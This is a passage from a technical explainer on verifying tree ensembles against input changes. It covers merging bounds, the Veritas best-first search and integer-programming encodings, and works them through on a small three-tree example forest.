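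When the region is small, often very little of the graph remains. Devos and colleagues give the example of someone aged 60 with height 180 and BMI 21, where each feature may change by less than 5. Only one leaf per tree remains, so there is a single combination of leaves to check.

### Few trees or few features

Chen and colleagues list the cliques by going through the trees one at a time. They first pair the leaves of trees 1 and 2 and keep the pairs that overlap, recording the box that each pair shares. Then they compare each of these boxes with the leaves of tree 3, and so on. A new leaf needs only one comparison per partial combination, because a leaf that overlaps the shared box overlaps all the earlier leaves in that combination. In the toy forest, the first step keeps 5 of 6 pairs, and the second keeps 10 of 15 triples.

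For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, they give the running time of exact verification as

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}.

The first term is the number of ways to choose one leaf per tree. The second comes from a theorem about graphs of overlapping boxes, but counting the cells of a grid gives a similar number. A binary tree with n leaves has n − 1 tests, so K trees have at most K(n − 1) thresholds on any one feature, which cut it into at most K(n − 1) + 1 intervals. Cutting all d features produces a grid with at most (K(n − 1) + 1)^d cells. All inputs in a cell follow the same path through every tree, so the number of leaf combinations cannot exceed the number of cells. The toy forest has two thresholds for age and one each for height and BMI, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. Below a height of 200, no tree tests whether the age is at least 50, so two pairs of cells merge and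 ten combinations remain.

If either the number of trees or the number of features is fixed, the running time is polynomial in the other quantities, but the bound is usually still very large. For an ensemble of 100 trees with 32 leaves each, the first term is about 10^150. The second is about 41 million with two features, 1.7 × 10^15 with four, and 10^38 with ten. With only five trees, the first term is about 34 million, however many features there are. These are upper limits, and a particular question can be much easier. Kumar's lateral-spreading model had 100 trees and four features, yet the logic solver took only a fraction of a second.

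*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) proves a hardness result for a task closely related to certification, finding a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction of a majority vote of trees. The task is co-W[1]-hard in the number of trees, K. This is the usual evidence that no algorithm can solve it in time f(K) times a power of n that does not grow with K. In an extended version with the same title, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) explain that many of their hardness proofs are based on the question of whether a model classifies all inputs alike. With two classes, this is certification over the whole input space.

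The number of trees thus matters more than their size. Bassan and colleagues conclude that ensembles remain intractable even when their trees are very small, but that a few larger trees can be analysed efficiently. Unfortunately, boosting typically produces many small trees.

### Upper bounds on the maximum

When the exact maximum is too hard to compute, an upper bound may be enough. Suppose we want to show that one class never outscores another in a region, and let v* be the maximum there of the first class's score minus the second's. If an upper bound on v* is negative, then v* is negative too, which proves the claim. A positive upper bound is inconclusive, because v* may be on either side of zero. To prove that a counterexample exists, we need a positive lower bound on v*. Any combination of leaves that an input in the region can reach gives a lower bound.

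The simplest upper bound comes from applying Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's quick method to the score difference. The method adds up each tree's highest value among the leaves that intersect the region.

For an example, restrict the toy forest to people with a height of at least 200 and compare class 0 with class 1. Six leaves remain, with these differences between the two counts:

| Tree | Leaf | Class 0 minus class 1 |
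|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age < 40 | 3 |
| 1 | Age ≥ 40 | −13 |
| 2 | Age < 50 | −14 |
| 2 | Age ≥ 50 | 5 |
| 3 | BMI < 28 | 7 |
| 3 | BMI ≥ 28 | −16 |

The per-tree bound is 3 + 5 + 7 = 15, which is inconclusive. The true maximum is −1 (see the earlier table of combinations). The whole gap comes from one impossible pair, since nobody is both under 40 and at least 50.

In the other half of the input space, below a height of 200, the same method succeeds at once when we compare class 0 with class 2. The highest reachable differences are 1, −11 and 7. Their sum is −3, which is negative and happens to be the exact maximum.

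Andriushchenko and Hein tested this simple bound on boosted trees of depth four, using it to certify test inputs against changes of a fixed size and comparing the results with those of an exact integer program. On normally trained models, the gap between the two varied a lot. For telling handwritten 2s from 6s, the exact method found that 10.4% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust, but the bound certified none of them. On cod-rna, a two-class dataset, the bound certified 52.9% of the inputs, compared with the exact figure of 62.4%. On their own robustly trained models, the two figures differed by at most half a percentage point on all eight datasets. This close agreement is partly to be expected, because their training method minimises a loss calculated from the same bound.

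Chen and colleagues also describe a tighter bound that takes account of the overlaps between neighbouring trees. Go through the trees in order, and for each leaf i with value v_i compute

best(i) = v_i + max of best(j), over the leaves j of the previous tree that overlap leaf i.

For the leaves of the first tree, best(i) is v_i. The highest best(i) among the leaves of the last tree is an upper bound on v*. The calculation uses dynamic programming, keeping one number per leaf instead of listing the paths that lead to it.

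In the example, the leaf of tree 2 for ages below 50 gets −14 + 3 = −11. The leaf for ages 50 and above overlaps only the second leaf of tree 1, so it gets 5 − 13 = −8. The leaf of tree 3 for a BMI below 28 then gets 7 − 8 = −1, and the leaf for a BMI of 28 or more gets −24. The bound is −1, so class 0 never outscores class 1 at these heights.

That success depends on the order of the trees. If tree 3 comes between the other two, the leaves that conflict over age are no longer in neighbouring trees. The path can go from the leaf for ages below 40 to the leaf for a low BMI, then to the leaf for ages from 50 up, so the bound is 15 again.

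### Merging groups of trees

To account for more conflicts, Chen and colleagues divide the trees into groups of T and list all the cliques within each group. Each clique becomes a new node whose box is the intersection of its leaves' boxes and whose value is the sum of their values. Each group then behaves like one larger tree, and either the per-tree bound or the path bound can be applied to these merged trees.

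Merging trees 1 and 2 in the example gives three nodes, with values −11 for ages below 40, −27 for ages from 40 to 50, and −8 for ages from 50 up. This removes the impossible pair, so the highest value is now −8, and adding 7 from tree 3 gives a bound of −1. If we merge trees 1 and 3 instead, all four pairs of leaves are possible and the highest value is 10. Adding 5 from tree 2 gives 15, the same bound as without merging.

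We can repeat the procedure, merging T of the merged trees at a time, so that about K/T^L groups remain after L levels. The per-tree bound never rises from one level to the next, because the best real combination within a group cannot exceed the sum of the best values of its parts. When one group is left, its nodes are exactly the leaf combinations of the whole ensemble, and the highest value is v*. This is an anytime bound, since we can stop after any level and keep the current value.

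With more than two classes, Chen and colleagues run the method on pairs of classes, so it has the same limits as the pairwise reduction. Over the whole input space, even complete merging cannot certify that the toy forest never predicts class 0. Storing all three class scores in every merged node would avoid this, because the last level would then give the class margin directly.

### The 2019 measurements

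Chen and colleagues tested merging on nine standard boosted ensembles. They used a binary search to find the largest radius that the method could certify around each test input, and compared the average with the exact average from Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program. These are the results with the per-tree bound after merging, measured on the rescaled features:

| Dataset | Trees | Features | Exact radius | Certified radius | Share of exact | Time, integer program | Time, merging |
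|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 10 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 99% | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| diabetes | 20 | 8 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 86% | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 22 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 87% | 4.64 s | 0.101 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1,000 | 784 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 81% | 23.0 s | 0.585 s |
| webspam | 100 | 254 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 66% | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |
| covtype | 80 | 54 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 79% | 355 s | 3.39 s |
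| MNIST | 200 | 784 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 100% | 367 s | 5.14 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 200 | 784 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 86% | 1,150 s | 11.8 s |
| HIGGS | 300 | 28 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 79% | 68 min | 1.29 s |

The certified radius was between 66% and 100% of the exact one. On HIGGS, a large particle-physics dataset, merging took 1.29 seconds per input, compared with 68 minutes for the integer program. For robustly trained versions of the models, the certified radius was between 70% and 100% of the exact one. On a robustly trained MNIST model with 200 trees, the method certified 78% of the test images for changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, taking 12.6 seconds per image.

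In the same experiments, searching only for counterexamples would have been misleading. On HIGGS, the nearest misclassified inputs that an attack method found were at an average distance of 0.015, more than five times the exact figure.

The integer program was so slow on covtype, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and HIGGS that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 50 inputs, while they averaged the certified radii over 500. The shares for these four datasets therefore compare averages over different sets of inputs, and the 100% for MNIST does not mean that every bound was exact.

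The times are also not directly comparable, because the integer program looked for the smallest misclassifying change, whereas merging answered ten questions about fixed radii. As *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes, a question about a fixed radius is potentially much easier than finding the smallest change. The easier question may account for some of the speed-up, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 3,000. More recent verifiers have overtaken both methods, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

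The path bound improved the results a little, but its effect on running time varied widely. On HIGGS it raised the share from 79% to 82% but increased the time to 22.1 seconds. On ijcnn1 the share rose from 87% to 90% and the time fell by almost half, probably because Chen and colleagues merged less on some models when they used the path bound.

### Why merging stalls

The later levels of merging take far more computation than the early ones. Suppose each tree has eight leaves inside the region and the trees are merged in pairs. A group of two trees has up to 64 nodes, a group of four up to 4,096, a group of eight up to about 17 million and a group of 16 up to about 2.8 × 10^14. Conflicts between leaves reduce these numbers, often by a lot, but the pattern stays the same. An ensemble of 50 trees needs six levels to reach the exact answer, and the fourth may already be too large to compute.

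On a 20-tree model for the diabetes data, Chen and colleagues saw the bound converge to the exact value as they added levels. The method is more likely to stop early for larger ensembles and larger regions. Devos and colleagues, who merged trees in pairs, plot runs that ended because merging ran out of time or memory. They also criticise how coarse the steps are. With M trees there are at most log2(M) levels, rounded up, so extra time improves the bound only if it is enough to finish another level.

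They also object that the method has no way to identify which merges will lower the bound. It merges every group at every level, including groups whose best leaves already overlap. Merging those groups cannot lower their best value and only makes the list of nodes longer. In the example, trees 1 and 3 were such a group. Merging them produced every possible pair and left the bound at 15, while merging trees 1 and 2 produced fewer nodes and lowered the bound by 16.

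Merging also doesn't return a counterexample before the last level, because the best nodes of the different groups may not overlap, and then no input reaches all of them. If merging stalls with a positive bound, the user has neither a certificate nor an input to inspect. Devos and colleagues built Veritas in response. It searches the same combinations but extends the most promising one first, adding one leaf at a time.

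## How Veritas searches a region

Veritas, short for "Verification of Trees using Anytime Search", is a form of best-first search, a general method for finding the best solution when each solution results from a series of choices. In 2021, Devos and colleagues described a version for ensembles with a single sum, and in 2024 they described the multiclass version.

### Best-first search

A best-first search keeps a queue of partial solutions. At each step it removes the most promising one, works out every way to make the next choice, and adds the results to the queue.

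The A* algorithm (pronounced "A star"), which dates from 1968, is usually explained with route planning. To find the shortest road between two towns, a program keeps a queue of partial routes. For each one, it adds the distance covered so far to the straight-line distance still to go, and it extends the route with the lowest total. No road is shorter than the straight line, so the total never exceeds the length of any full trip that begins with that partial route. When a complete route reaches the front of the queue, every other trip is at least as long, and the program can stop.

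Veritas uses A* to find a maximum instead of a minimum, so its estimate of how much the remaining trees can add to the output must never be too low.

### Partial combinations and their bounds

In Veritas, a state consists of a partial leaf combination, which contains leaves from some of the trees, and its box, which is the set of inputs that reach all of those leaves. The search starts from a state with no leaves. To expand a state, Veritas picks a tree that has no leaf in the state yet and creates one new state for each of that tree's leaves that overlaps the box. A state with a leaf from every tree is a complete leaf combination.

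For an ensemble with a single sum, each state s has two numbers. The first, g(s), adds up the values of the leaves already in the state, plus the base score if there is one. The second, h(s), looks at each remaining tree, takes the highest value among the leaves that still overlap the box, and adds these up. Their sum is the state's bound:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s).

For example, when we compare class 0 with class 1 in the toy forest, the leaf differences are 3 and −13 in tree 1, −1, −14 and 5 in tree 2, and 7, −1 and −16 in tree 3. At the start no leaf is fixed, so the bound is the sum of the largest difference in each tree, 3 + 5 + 7 = 15.

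Expanding tree 1 gives two states. For ages below 40, the 5 in tree 2 is unreachable because it requires an age of at least 50, so the bound falls to 3 − 1 + 7 = 9. For ages of 40 or more, the bound is −13 + 5 + 7 = −1. Veritas expands the state with the higher bound by adding the leaves of tree 2. The bound stays at 9 for heights below 200 and falls to −4 for heights of 200 or more. The next expansion completes two combinations, with values of 9 for a BMI below 28 and 1 for a BMI of 28 or more. The complete combination with the value 9 is now at the front of the queue, so Veritas has found the maximum after completing only two of the ten combinations. It matches the maximum in the earlier table.

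### Why the first complete combination is optimal

The first of the argument's two steps is to show that h never underestimates what the remaining trees can add. For any complete combination that extends a state s, some input reaches all its leaves. This input lies in the box of s, so each added leaf overlaps that box. For each remaining tree, h uses the highest value among the leaves that overlap the box, so the added leaf's value cannot exceed it. The same holds for the sum over the remaining trees, so f(s) is at least as high as the value of every complete combination that extends s. Estimates with this property are called admissible.

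The second step is to show that the queue never loses a combination. At the start, every combination extends the empty state. When Veritas expands a state, the leaves of the next tree divide that state's box among the new states without gaps or overlaps, so each combination that extended the old state extends exactly one of the new ones.

When a complete combination reaches the front of the queue, its bound is its actual value because no trees remain. Every other combination extends some state in the queue, and that state's bound is no higher, so the combination at the front is optimal.

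Devos and colleagues also prove in their preprint that h is consistent, which means that the bound never rises when a state gains a leaf. Adding a leaf can only shrink the box, so the box cannot overlap more of the remaining leaves than before, and the highest value among those it overlaps cannot increase. The highest bound in the queue therefore never rises during the search.

### The region removes leaves first

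To check a region smaller than the whole input space, Veritas first discards every leaf whose box lies outside the region, as merging does. For people aged 60 or over, tree 1 keeps only its leaf for ages from 40 up, and tree 2 loses its leaf for ages below 50. The starting bound for class 0 against class 1 is then −13 + 5 + 7 = −1, down from 15 for the whole input space. Because the bound is negative, class 0 never outscores class 1 in this region, and the search doesn't need to expand anything to prove it.

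Discarding leaves in advance is enough when the region is a box, because leaves that overlap the region and each other always share a point inside it. Other constraints need a check during the search. For example, Devos and colleagues trained a model in 2021 to predict the number of views of a YouTube video from the words in its title and description. They used Veritas to find which words would raise the prediction most, with a limit on how many it could add. Several leaves together may require too many words even though no single leaf breaks the limit. Veritas therefore tests each new state and rejects it if no permitted input can reach its leaves. It can then skip all extensions of that state, because adding leaves cannot allow any new inputs. For a video with the words "epic" and "challenge", the search found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the predicted views by almost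 five orders of magnitude.

For complicated constraints, deciding whether a permitted input exists can itself be a hard logic problem. Jain and colleagues found that the multiclass version accepted only boxes, which is why they needed the extra trees mentioned earlier.

### Bounding the class margin

With several classes, a state needs a bound on the target's lead over its strongest rival. Devos and colleagues obtain one by being optimistic about the target and pessimistic about everyone else. For each tree, consider the leaves that overlap the box of s. If the state already contains a leaf from that tree, this is the only one. Then define

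U_0(s) = the sum over all trees of the highest value for class 0,

L_c(s) = the sum over all trees of the lowest value for rival c.

No input in the box gives class 0 a score above U_0(s), and none gives rival c a score below L_c(s). The bound on the margin is

f(s) = U_0(s) − max over c ≠ 0 of L_c(s).

When a state gains a leaf, its box shrinks and no tree gains a reachable leaf. In each tree, the highest value for class 0 then cannot rise, and the lowest value for each rival cannot fall. So U_0 cannot rise and no L_c can fall. The largest L_c cannot fall either, even if a different rival now has it, so f never rises along a path. In a complete combination each tree has only one reachable leaf, so f is the exact class margin. The bound of any state is therefore at least as high as the margin of every complete combination that extends it, and the argument about the queue applies as before.

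We can tighten the bound for random forests. The highest value for class 0 and the lowest for a rival may come from different leaves of the same tree, and no single input can reach both. For example, a tree with the leaves [5, 5] and [0, 0] never favours either class, but it adds 5 − 0 = 5 to the bound. We could instead take the largest difference within a single leaf of each tree, add these differences across trees for each rival, and keep the smallest total. This doesn't change the bound for boosted trees, because each tree contributes to only one class.

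### The search on the toy forest

The table of all ten combinations already showed that the toy forest never predicts class 0. Veritas can prove this without listing them. These are the states that it creates if it takes the trees in their given order:

| State | Class 0 at most | Class 1 at least | Class 2 at least | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 18 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Age < 40 | 16 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
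| Age ≥ 40 | 18 | 19 | 13 | −1 |
| Age < 40, Height < 200 | 15 | 6 | 18 | −3 |
| Age < 40, Height ≥ 200 | 16 | 20 | 8 | −4 |

The starting bound is 18 − 5 = 13. Expanding tree 1 replaces the first state with two, with bounds of 8 and −1. Veritas continues with the state whose bound is 8 and adds the leaves of tree 2, which gives states with bounds of −3 and −4.

The queue now contains three states, with bounds of −1, −3 and −4. Their boxes cover every possible person, and all three bounds are negative, so no person can have a positive margin for class 0. Veritas has proved that the forest never predicts class 0 after two expansions, without visiting any complete combination.

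Each negative bound also shows which class outscores class 0 throughout the box. Class 1 does so for everyone aged 40 or over and for younger people with a height of at least 200, and class 2 does so for everyone else. The search has thus divided the input space into boxes on which pairwise comparisons succeed. To check the certificate, someone could recompute the sums for these three boxes and confirm that the boxes leave no gaps, although for a large model the list of boxes could be very long.

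To find the exact maximum, Veritas has to continue by expanding the state for ages from 40 up, which has the highest bound. It gets bounds of −11 for heights below 200, −20 for taller people aged 40 to 50, and −1 for taller people aged 50 or over. Expanding the last of these completes two combinations, with margins of −1 for a BMI below 28 and −24 for a higher one. The first is now at the front of the queue, so −1 is the true maximum, found after four expansions in total.

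The modified forest from the discussion of pairwise comparisons has slightly lower counts for class 1. In this forest, the state for ages from 40 up has a bound of 1 instead of −1, so the search cannot stop after two expansions. It follows the same path and reaches the scores [18, 17, 13], a counterexample with a margin of 1. The search on the margin thus distinguishes the two forests, although their pairwise maxima are identical.

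A small region can need even less work. The box of radius 20 around the person aged 32 with Height 175 and BMI 20 overlaps five of the eight leaves. With class 0 as the target, the starting bound is 15 − 18 = −3, which already certifies that no input in the box is assigned class 0. With class 1 as the target, the starting bound is 23 − 18 = 5, and one expansion of tree 1 gives bounds of −11 and −3, which rule out class 1 too. This agrees with the earlier hand check, in which every input in the box was assigned class 2.

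### Which tree comes next

The order in which Veritas expands the trees affects how soon it finds the certificate. If we expand tree 2 first in the toy forest, the three new states have bounds of −3, −4 and −1, and the proof is complete after one expansion. If we start with tree 3, the leaf for a BMI below 28 still has a bound of 13, so the expansion doesn't lower the bound for the largest group of inputs.

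In 2021, Devos and colleagues described Veritas as adding one leaf per tree in a fixed order. In their 2024 description, Veritas can expand any tree that is still unresolved, meaning that more than one of its leaves overlaps the state's box. A tree can become resolved without being expanded itself. For example, choosing tree 2's leaf for ages 50 and up also resolves tree 1, because everyone who is at least 50 is also at least 40. The proof of optimality works for either rule because the leaves of any one tree divide the box without gaps.

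Because of this, one inequality in the published proof for the multiclass version is false. The proof treats h separately from g and relies on a rival's share of h being at most the value of the newly chosen leaf plus the rival's share of h afterwards. At the start of the toy search, class 1's share is 3. Tree 2's leaf for ages 50 and up has the value 0 for class 1, and the share afterwards is 1, from tree 3 alone, so the inequality would require 3 to be at most 0 + 1. It fails because tree 1 is now resolved and its 18 counts have moved from h to g. The result still holds because Veritas ranks states by the sum of g and h, which behaves as shown above.

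The two papers also relax the search in different ways, which affects how to interpret the setting ε that appears in both. The Veritas README covers installation and the conversion of models from XGBoost, LightGBM and scikit-learn, but not the order of the trees, the relaxation or the stopping rule, so it doesn't settle which version the code follows. The README's example converts a two-class forest of three trees. Each leaf stores a probability for one class, and the base score is −1.5, so the ensemble's sum is positive exactly when the average probability is above one half.

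### Upper and lower bounds along the way

The highest bound in the queue is an anytime upper bound on the maximum margin, because every combination extends some state in the queue. In the toy search it goes from 13 to 8 to −1. (If the search has already removed a complete combination from the queue, its margin has to count as well.)

Veritas needs a complete combination to get a lower bound, but plain A* often finds its first one only at the end of the search. A state with few leaves has many trees left, and h uses an optimistic estimate for each of them, so shallow states tend to have high bounds and the search keeps returning to them.

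To get complete combinations sooner, Devos and colleagues borrowed an idea from an algorithm called Anytime Repairing A*. They multiply h by a factor ε between 0 and 1 and rank the states by

g(s) + ε h(s).

Suppose one state has g = 2 and h = 40, and another, with most of its leaves already chosen, has g = 20 and h = 5. The plain search expands the first state because its g + h is larger, 42 against 25. With ε = 0.2, g + εh is 10 for the first state and 21 for the second, so the search expands the second. Each time Veritas finds a complete combination, it can raise ε and continue with the same queue. When ε reaches 1, it is running the plain search again.

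The 2021 paper gives a guarantee for the relaxed search: if it returns an input with the value v, the optimum is at most v/ε. The paper leaves out a necessary condition, because the guarantee can fail when the sums are negative. For example, when class 0 is compared with class 1 in the toy forest for heights of at least 200, the maximum is −1. If a relaxed search with ε = 0.5 returned the combination with this value, the formula would wrongly put the optimum at −2 or lower. Adding a constant to the leaves and subtracting it from the base score makes the leaf values non-negative, but the guarantee then applies to the shifted sum, not the margin. Certificates don't depend on the guarantee, since they can use the highest unrelaxed bound in the queue. Devos and colleagues found that the upper bounds from plain A* usually improved faster, and they used the relaxed search mainly to find concrete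 inputs.

In the 2024 version, the relaxation is additive. Veritas considers all states whose bounds are within ε of the highest one and chooses among them by a second criterion, such as the number of leaves already fixed. If the highest bound is 8 and ε is 2, it may expand any state with a bound of 6 or more. Any complete combination it selects then has a margin of at least 6, and the optimum is at most 8, so the result is within 2 of the optimum. This reasoning also works for negative margins. An ε near 0 makes the 2024 search almost exact, but it makes the 2021 search ignore most of h's contribution.

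How close the bounds get depends heavily on the problem. In their preprint, Devos and colleagues generated 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets, using ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with depths from 3 to 8. Each problem restricted some features to intervals and asked for the ensemble's highest output. They gave Veritas 30 seconds and 4 GB of memory per problem and measured the gap between the two bounds as a share of the upper bound. The gap was at most 50% in more than 95% of cases on three of the datasets, but in only 69% on Higgs. Merging achieved a gap that small in only 3% to 11% of cases. Veritas had a better upper bound than merging in every case and a better lower bound in more than 99%. The exceptions were problems where the relaxed search found no complete combination in time.

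A tighter bound does not always change the answer to a yes-or-no question. In the 1,260 binary searches of the earlier MNIST experiment, Veritas gave a tighter upper bound than merging in all 12,600 steps, but this improved the final distance in only 15.5% of the searches. In the others, both bounds were on the same side of zero at every step that affected the result.

### Looking for counterexamples in a few features

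Another way to find counterexamples early is to search a smaller region first. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, noticed that the counterexamples for a given model tend to change the same few features. They generated 10,000 counterexamples for each of the MNIST and webspam datasets, and fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the counterexamples.

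Their method therefore keeps all other features at the values of the original input. This removes every branch that the fixed values rule out, and Veritas searches the smaller trees with a short time limit. A counterexample from this search is also valid for the full model, because the input follows the same path in the full trees. If the search proves that the smaller region has no counterexample, one that changes other features may still exist. The method then searches the full region, so it can still produce a certificate.

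Cascioli and colleagues rank the features by how often earlier counterexamples changed them, then select the top 5%. They use a statistical test to check whether this selection would miss too many counterexamples. If it might, they try 10%, 20% and 30% in turn, and use 40% if those also fail the test. The method is intended for checking many inputs to the same model, because the ranking needs counterexamples from earlier checks.

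### What Veritas can report at a time limit

For a question about a target class, Veritas doesn't have to find the exact maximum. It can stop as soon as one of its bounds has the right sign. When time runs out, there are three possible outcomes:

| Bounds on the maximum margin | Outcome | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound below zero | Certified | A proof that the model never predicts the target class in the region |
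| Lower bound above zero | Refuted | A concrete counterexample |
| Neither | Undecided | An interval that contains the maximum |

Cascioli and colleagues label these outcomes UNSAT, SAT and TIMEOUT. A refutation also includes the box of the final combination, which can help show what the counterexamples in it have in common. If the upper bound is exactly zero, the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

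Veritas returns the exact maximum when the unrelaxed search runs until a complete combination reaches the front of the queue, which always happens given enough time and memory. If the search is relaxed or stops earlier, Veritas only bounds the maximum. A bound can still fully prove the answer to the yes-or-no question, as in the toy search, where the upper bound was below zero before any combination was complete. The papers call the method approximate, which describes how people usually run it on large models, but this does not weaken its certificates.

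A failed search for counterexamples does not certify a region. For example, if the additive relaxation with ε = 1 returns a combination with a margin of −0.5, the maximum margin may be as high as 0.5, and the model might predict the target class somewhere in the region. Only the upper bound can rule this out.

### Comparing two inputs

The 2021 version can also search for a pair of inputs, x₁ and x₂, that maximises T₂(x₂) − T₁(x₁), where T₁ and T₂ are two ensembles or the same one twice. Devos and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that wants to know how much a single attribute can change the predicted health of a middle-aged woman. The inputs then describe two women who differ only in that attribute. Each state contains one partial combination per input, and Veritas extends them in turn. It bounds the difference using the highest reachable leaf values for x₂ and the lowest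 for x₁, so the bound is never too low. If T₁ always returns zero, this becomes the ordinary search for a single input.

### The worst case and the queue

In the worst case, Veritas, like merging, has to go through on the order of L^M combinations for M trees with an average of L leaves. In practice, though, Veritas can reach a complete combination through a single chain of partial ones, whereas merging has to list all the smaller combinations before larger ones. For a boosted ensemble with M trees for each of C classes, the exponent in the multiclass search is C × M.

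To compute h for a new state, Veritas checks which leaves of the remaining trees overlap the state's box. This can take about M × L checks, or up to 3,200 per state for 100 trees with 32 leaves each.

To produce a certificate, the search has to expand every partial combination whose bound is above zero, because it cannot stop while any state in the queue has a positive bound. The number of expansions depends on how tight the bounds are and which tree the search expands at each state, but not on the order in which it visits the states. In the toy forest, the choice of tree made the difference between one expansion and two. Visiting the most promising state first helps with the other two tasks, lowering the upper bound quickly and finding a counterexample if there is one.

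Veritas can run out of memory before it runs out of time, because A* has to keep every state that it has created but not yet expanded. In the robustness experiments of 2021, Devos and colleagues limited Veritas to 1 GiB of memory and it never used more than 150 MiB, while merging often failed with 4 GiB and needed a limit of 8 GiB. Those experiments searched small regions around single inputs, where most leaves are unreachable. The queue can grow much larger when Veritas searches the whole input space. If the user only needs a yes or a no, the search could save memory by deleting states with negative bounds as soon as they appear, since none of them can lead to a counterexample. It would then no longer be able to report the exact maximum when the answer is no.

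## Encoding the question for integer-programming and logic solvers

Merging and Veritas are search methods built for trees. We can also translate the question into a form that a general-purpose solver accepts. Kantchelian and colleagues did this in 2016 with a mixed-integer linear program, and in 2024 Devos and colleagues still called this approach the most widely used for checking robustness. Logic solvers take formulas that are easier to read but are usually slower.

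### Linear programs and branch and bound

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables, subject to constraints such as 2x + 3y ≤ 10. Solvers handle even large linear programs quickly. If some variables must be whole numbers, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which is NP-hard in general. For tree ensembles, the whole-number variables take only the values 0 and 1.

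The standard method for these problems is branch and bound. It first lets each 0/1 variable take any value from 0 to 1. The resulting linear program, called the linear relaxation, allows every solution of the original problem and some others, so its maximum is an upper bound on the original maximum. If one of these variables comes out fractional, the solver creates two subproblems, with the variable set to 0 in one and 1 in the other, and solves the relaxation of each. It keeps the best whole-number solution found so far and discards any subproblem whose bound is no higher than that solution's value.

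Like branch and bound, Veritas keeps a list of subproblems with upper bounds. It splits a subproblem by choosing a leaf of one tree, whereas branch and bound fixes the outcome of one threshold test, which may occur in many trees.

### Every constraint for one tree

Kantchelian and colleagues create one binary variable for each distinct test, with the value 1 if the test is true. The toy forest has five internal nodes but only four distinct tests, because trees 2 and 3 both test whether height is below 200. The variables are a40 (Age < 40), a50 (Age < 50), h (Height < 200) and b (BMI < 28).

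Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise:

| Leaf | Tree | Tests on the path | Class 0 minus class 1 | Class 0 minus class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | Age < 40 | 3 | 1 |
| l2 | 1 | Age ≥ 40 | −13 | −7 |
| l3 | 2 | Height < 200 | −1 | −11 |
| l4 | 2 | Height ≥ 200, Age < 50 | −14 | 0 |
| l5 | 2 | Height ≥ 200, Age ≥ 50 | 5 | 5 |
| l6 | 3 | BMI < 28 | 7 | 7 |
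| l7 | 3 | BMI ≥ 28, Height < 200 | −1 | −12 |
| l8 | 3 | BMI ≥ 28, Height ≥ 200 | −16 | −1 |

These are all the constraints for tree 2:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h and a50 are 0 or 1 | Each test is either false or true |
| l3, l4 and l5 lie between 0 and 1 | Leaf variables may be fractional |
| l3 + l4 + l5 = 1 | The input reaches one leaf |
| l3 = h | The input goes left at the root exactly when Height < 200 |
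| l4 + l5 = 1 − h | Otherwise it goes right |
| l4 ≤ a50 | Leaf l4 requires Age < 50 |
| l5 ≤ 1 − a50 | Leaf l5 requires Age ≥ 50 |

For someone of height 205 aged 45, h is 0 and a50 is 1. Then l3 and l5 must be 0, and the sum forces l4 to be 1. The constraints for the inner test are inequalities because an input may not reach that test. For someone of height 175, for example, l4 and l5 are both 0 whatever the age.

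The other two trees follow the same pattern:

l1 + l2 = 1, l1 = a40, l2 = 1 − a40

l6 + l7 + l8 = 1, l6 = b, l7 + l8 = 1 − b, l7 ≤ h, l8 ≤ 1 − h

The program also needs the constraint a40 ≤ a50, because anyone under 40 is under 50. In general, if a model compares a feature with K thresholds, sorted from lowest to highest, the program includes the constraints p1 ≤ p2 ≤ … ≤ pK on their variables.

The leaf variables can be continuous because the constraints force them to 0 or 1 once every test variable is 0 or 1. The solver therefore needs to branch on only four of the twelve variables in the toy forest. The encoding also avoids "big-M" constants, large numbers that switch constraints on and off and tend to make the relaxation looser. Its size grows only linearly with the size of the model, so the hard part is solving the program.

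### From the nearest counterexample to a region

The original program looks for the smallest change that makes a two-class model misclassify an input. For the max norm, it adds a variable r for the distance and minimises it. For our person aged 32 with Height 175 and BMI 20, the constraints on r are

25(1 − h) ≤ r

8(1 − a40) + 10(1 − a50) ≤ r

8(1 − b) ≤ r

Reaching a height of 200 costs 25, reaching age 40 costs 8, and going on to age 50 costs another 10.

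We can check a region without r by fixing each test that has the same result throughout the region. If the region confines a feature to the interval from u to v, the test "feature < τ" is always true when v < τ and always false when u ≥ τ. All other tests stay free. In the region of radius 20 around this person, everyone is shorter than 200, so we set h to 1. The constraints then force l4, l5 and l8 to 0, which removes the unreachable leaves. The other three tests stay free.

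The solver can then either maximise the margin or look for any solution with a positive one. The second search can be much faster. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, used an encoding based on that of Kantchelian and colleagues to look for glitches. A glitch is a place where a model's output jumps up and back down, or down and back up, as one feature rises slightly. The search for the largest glitch reached the 5,000-second limit on five of their 15 models, while the search for any glitch above a given size reached it on only one. The other 14 searches for any such glitch all found one, so this comparison shows little about how long it takes to prove that none exists.

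### One inequality per rival

Extending the program to a targeted multiclass question takes very little. Every class score is a weighted sum of the same leaf variables, so each comparison with a rival is linear. For class 0 in the toy forest, we maximise a new variable t subject to

t ≤ 3·l1 − 13·l2 − l3 − 14·l4 + 5·l5 + 7·l6 − l7 − 16·l8

t ≤ l1 − 7·l2 − 11·l3 + 5·l5 + 7·l6 − 12·l7 − l8

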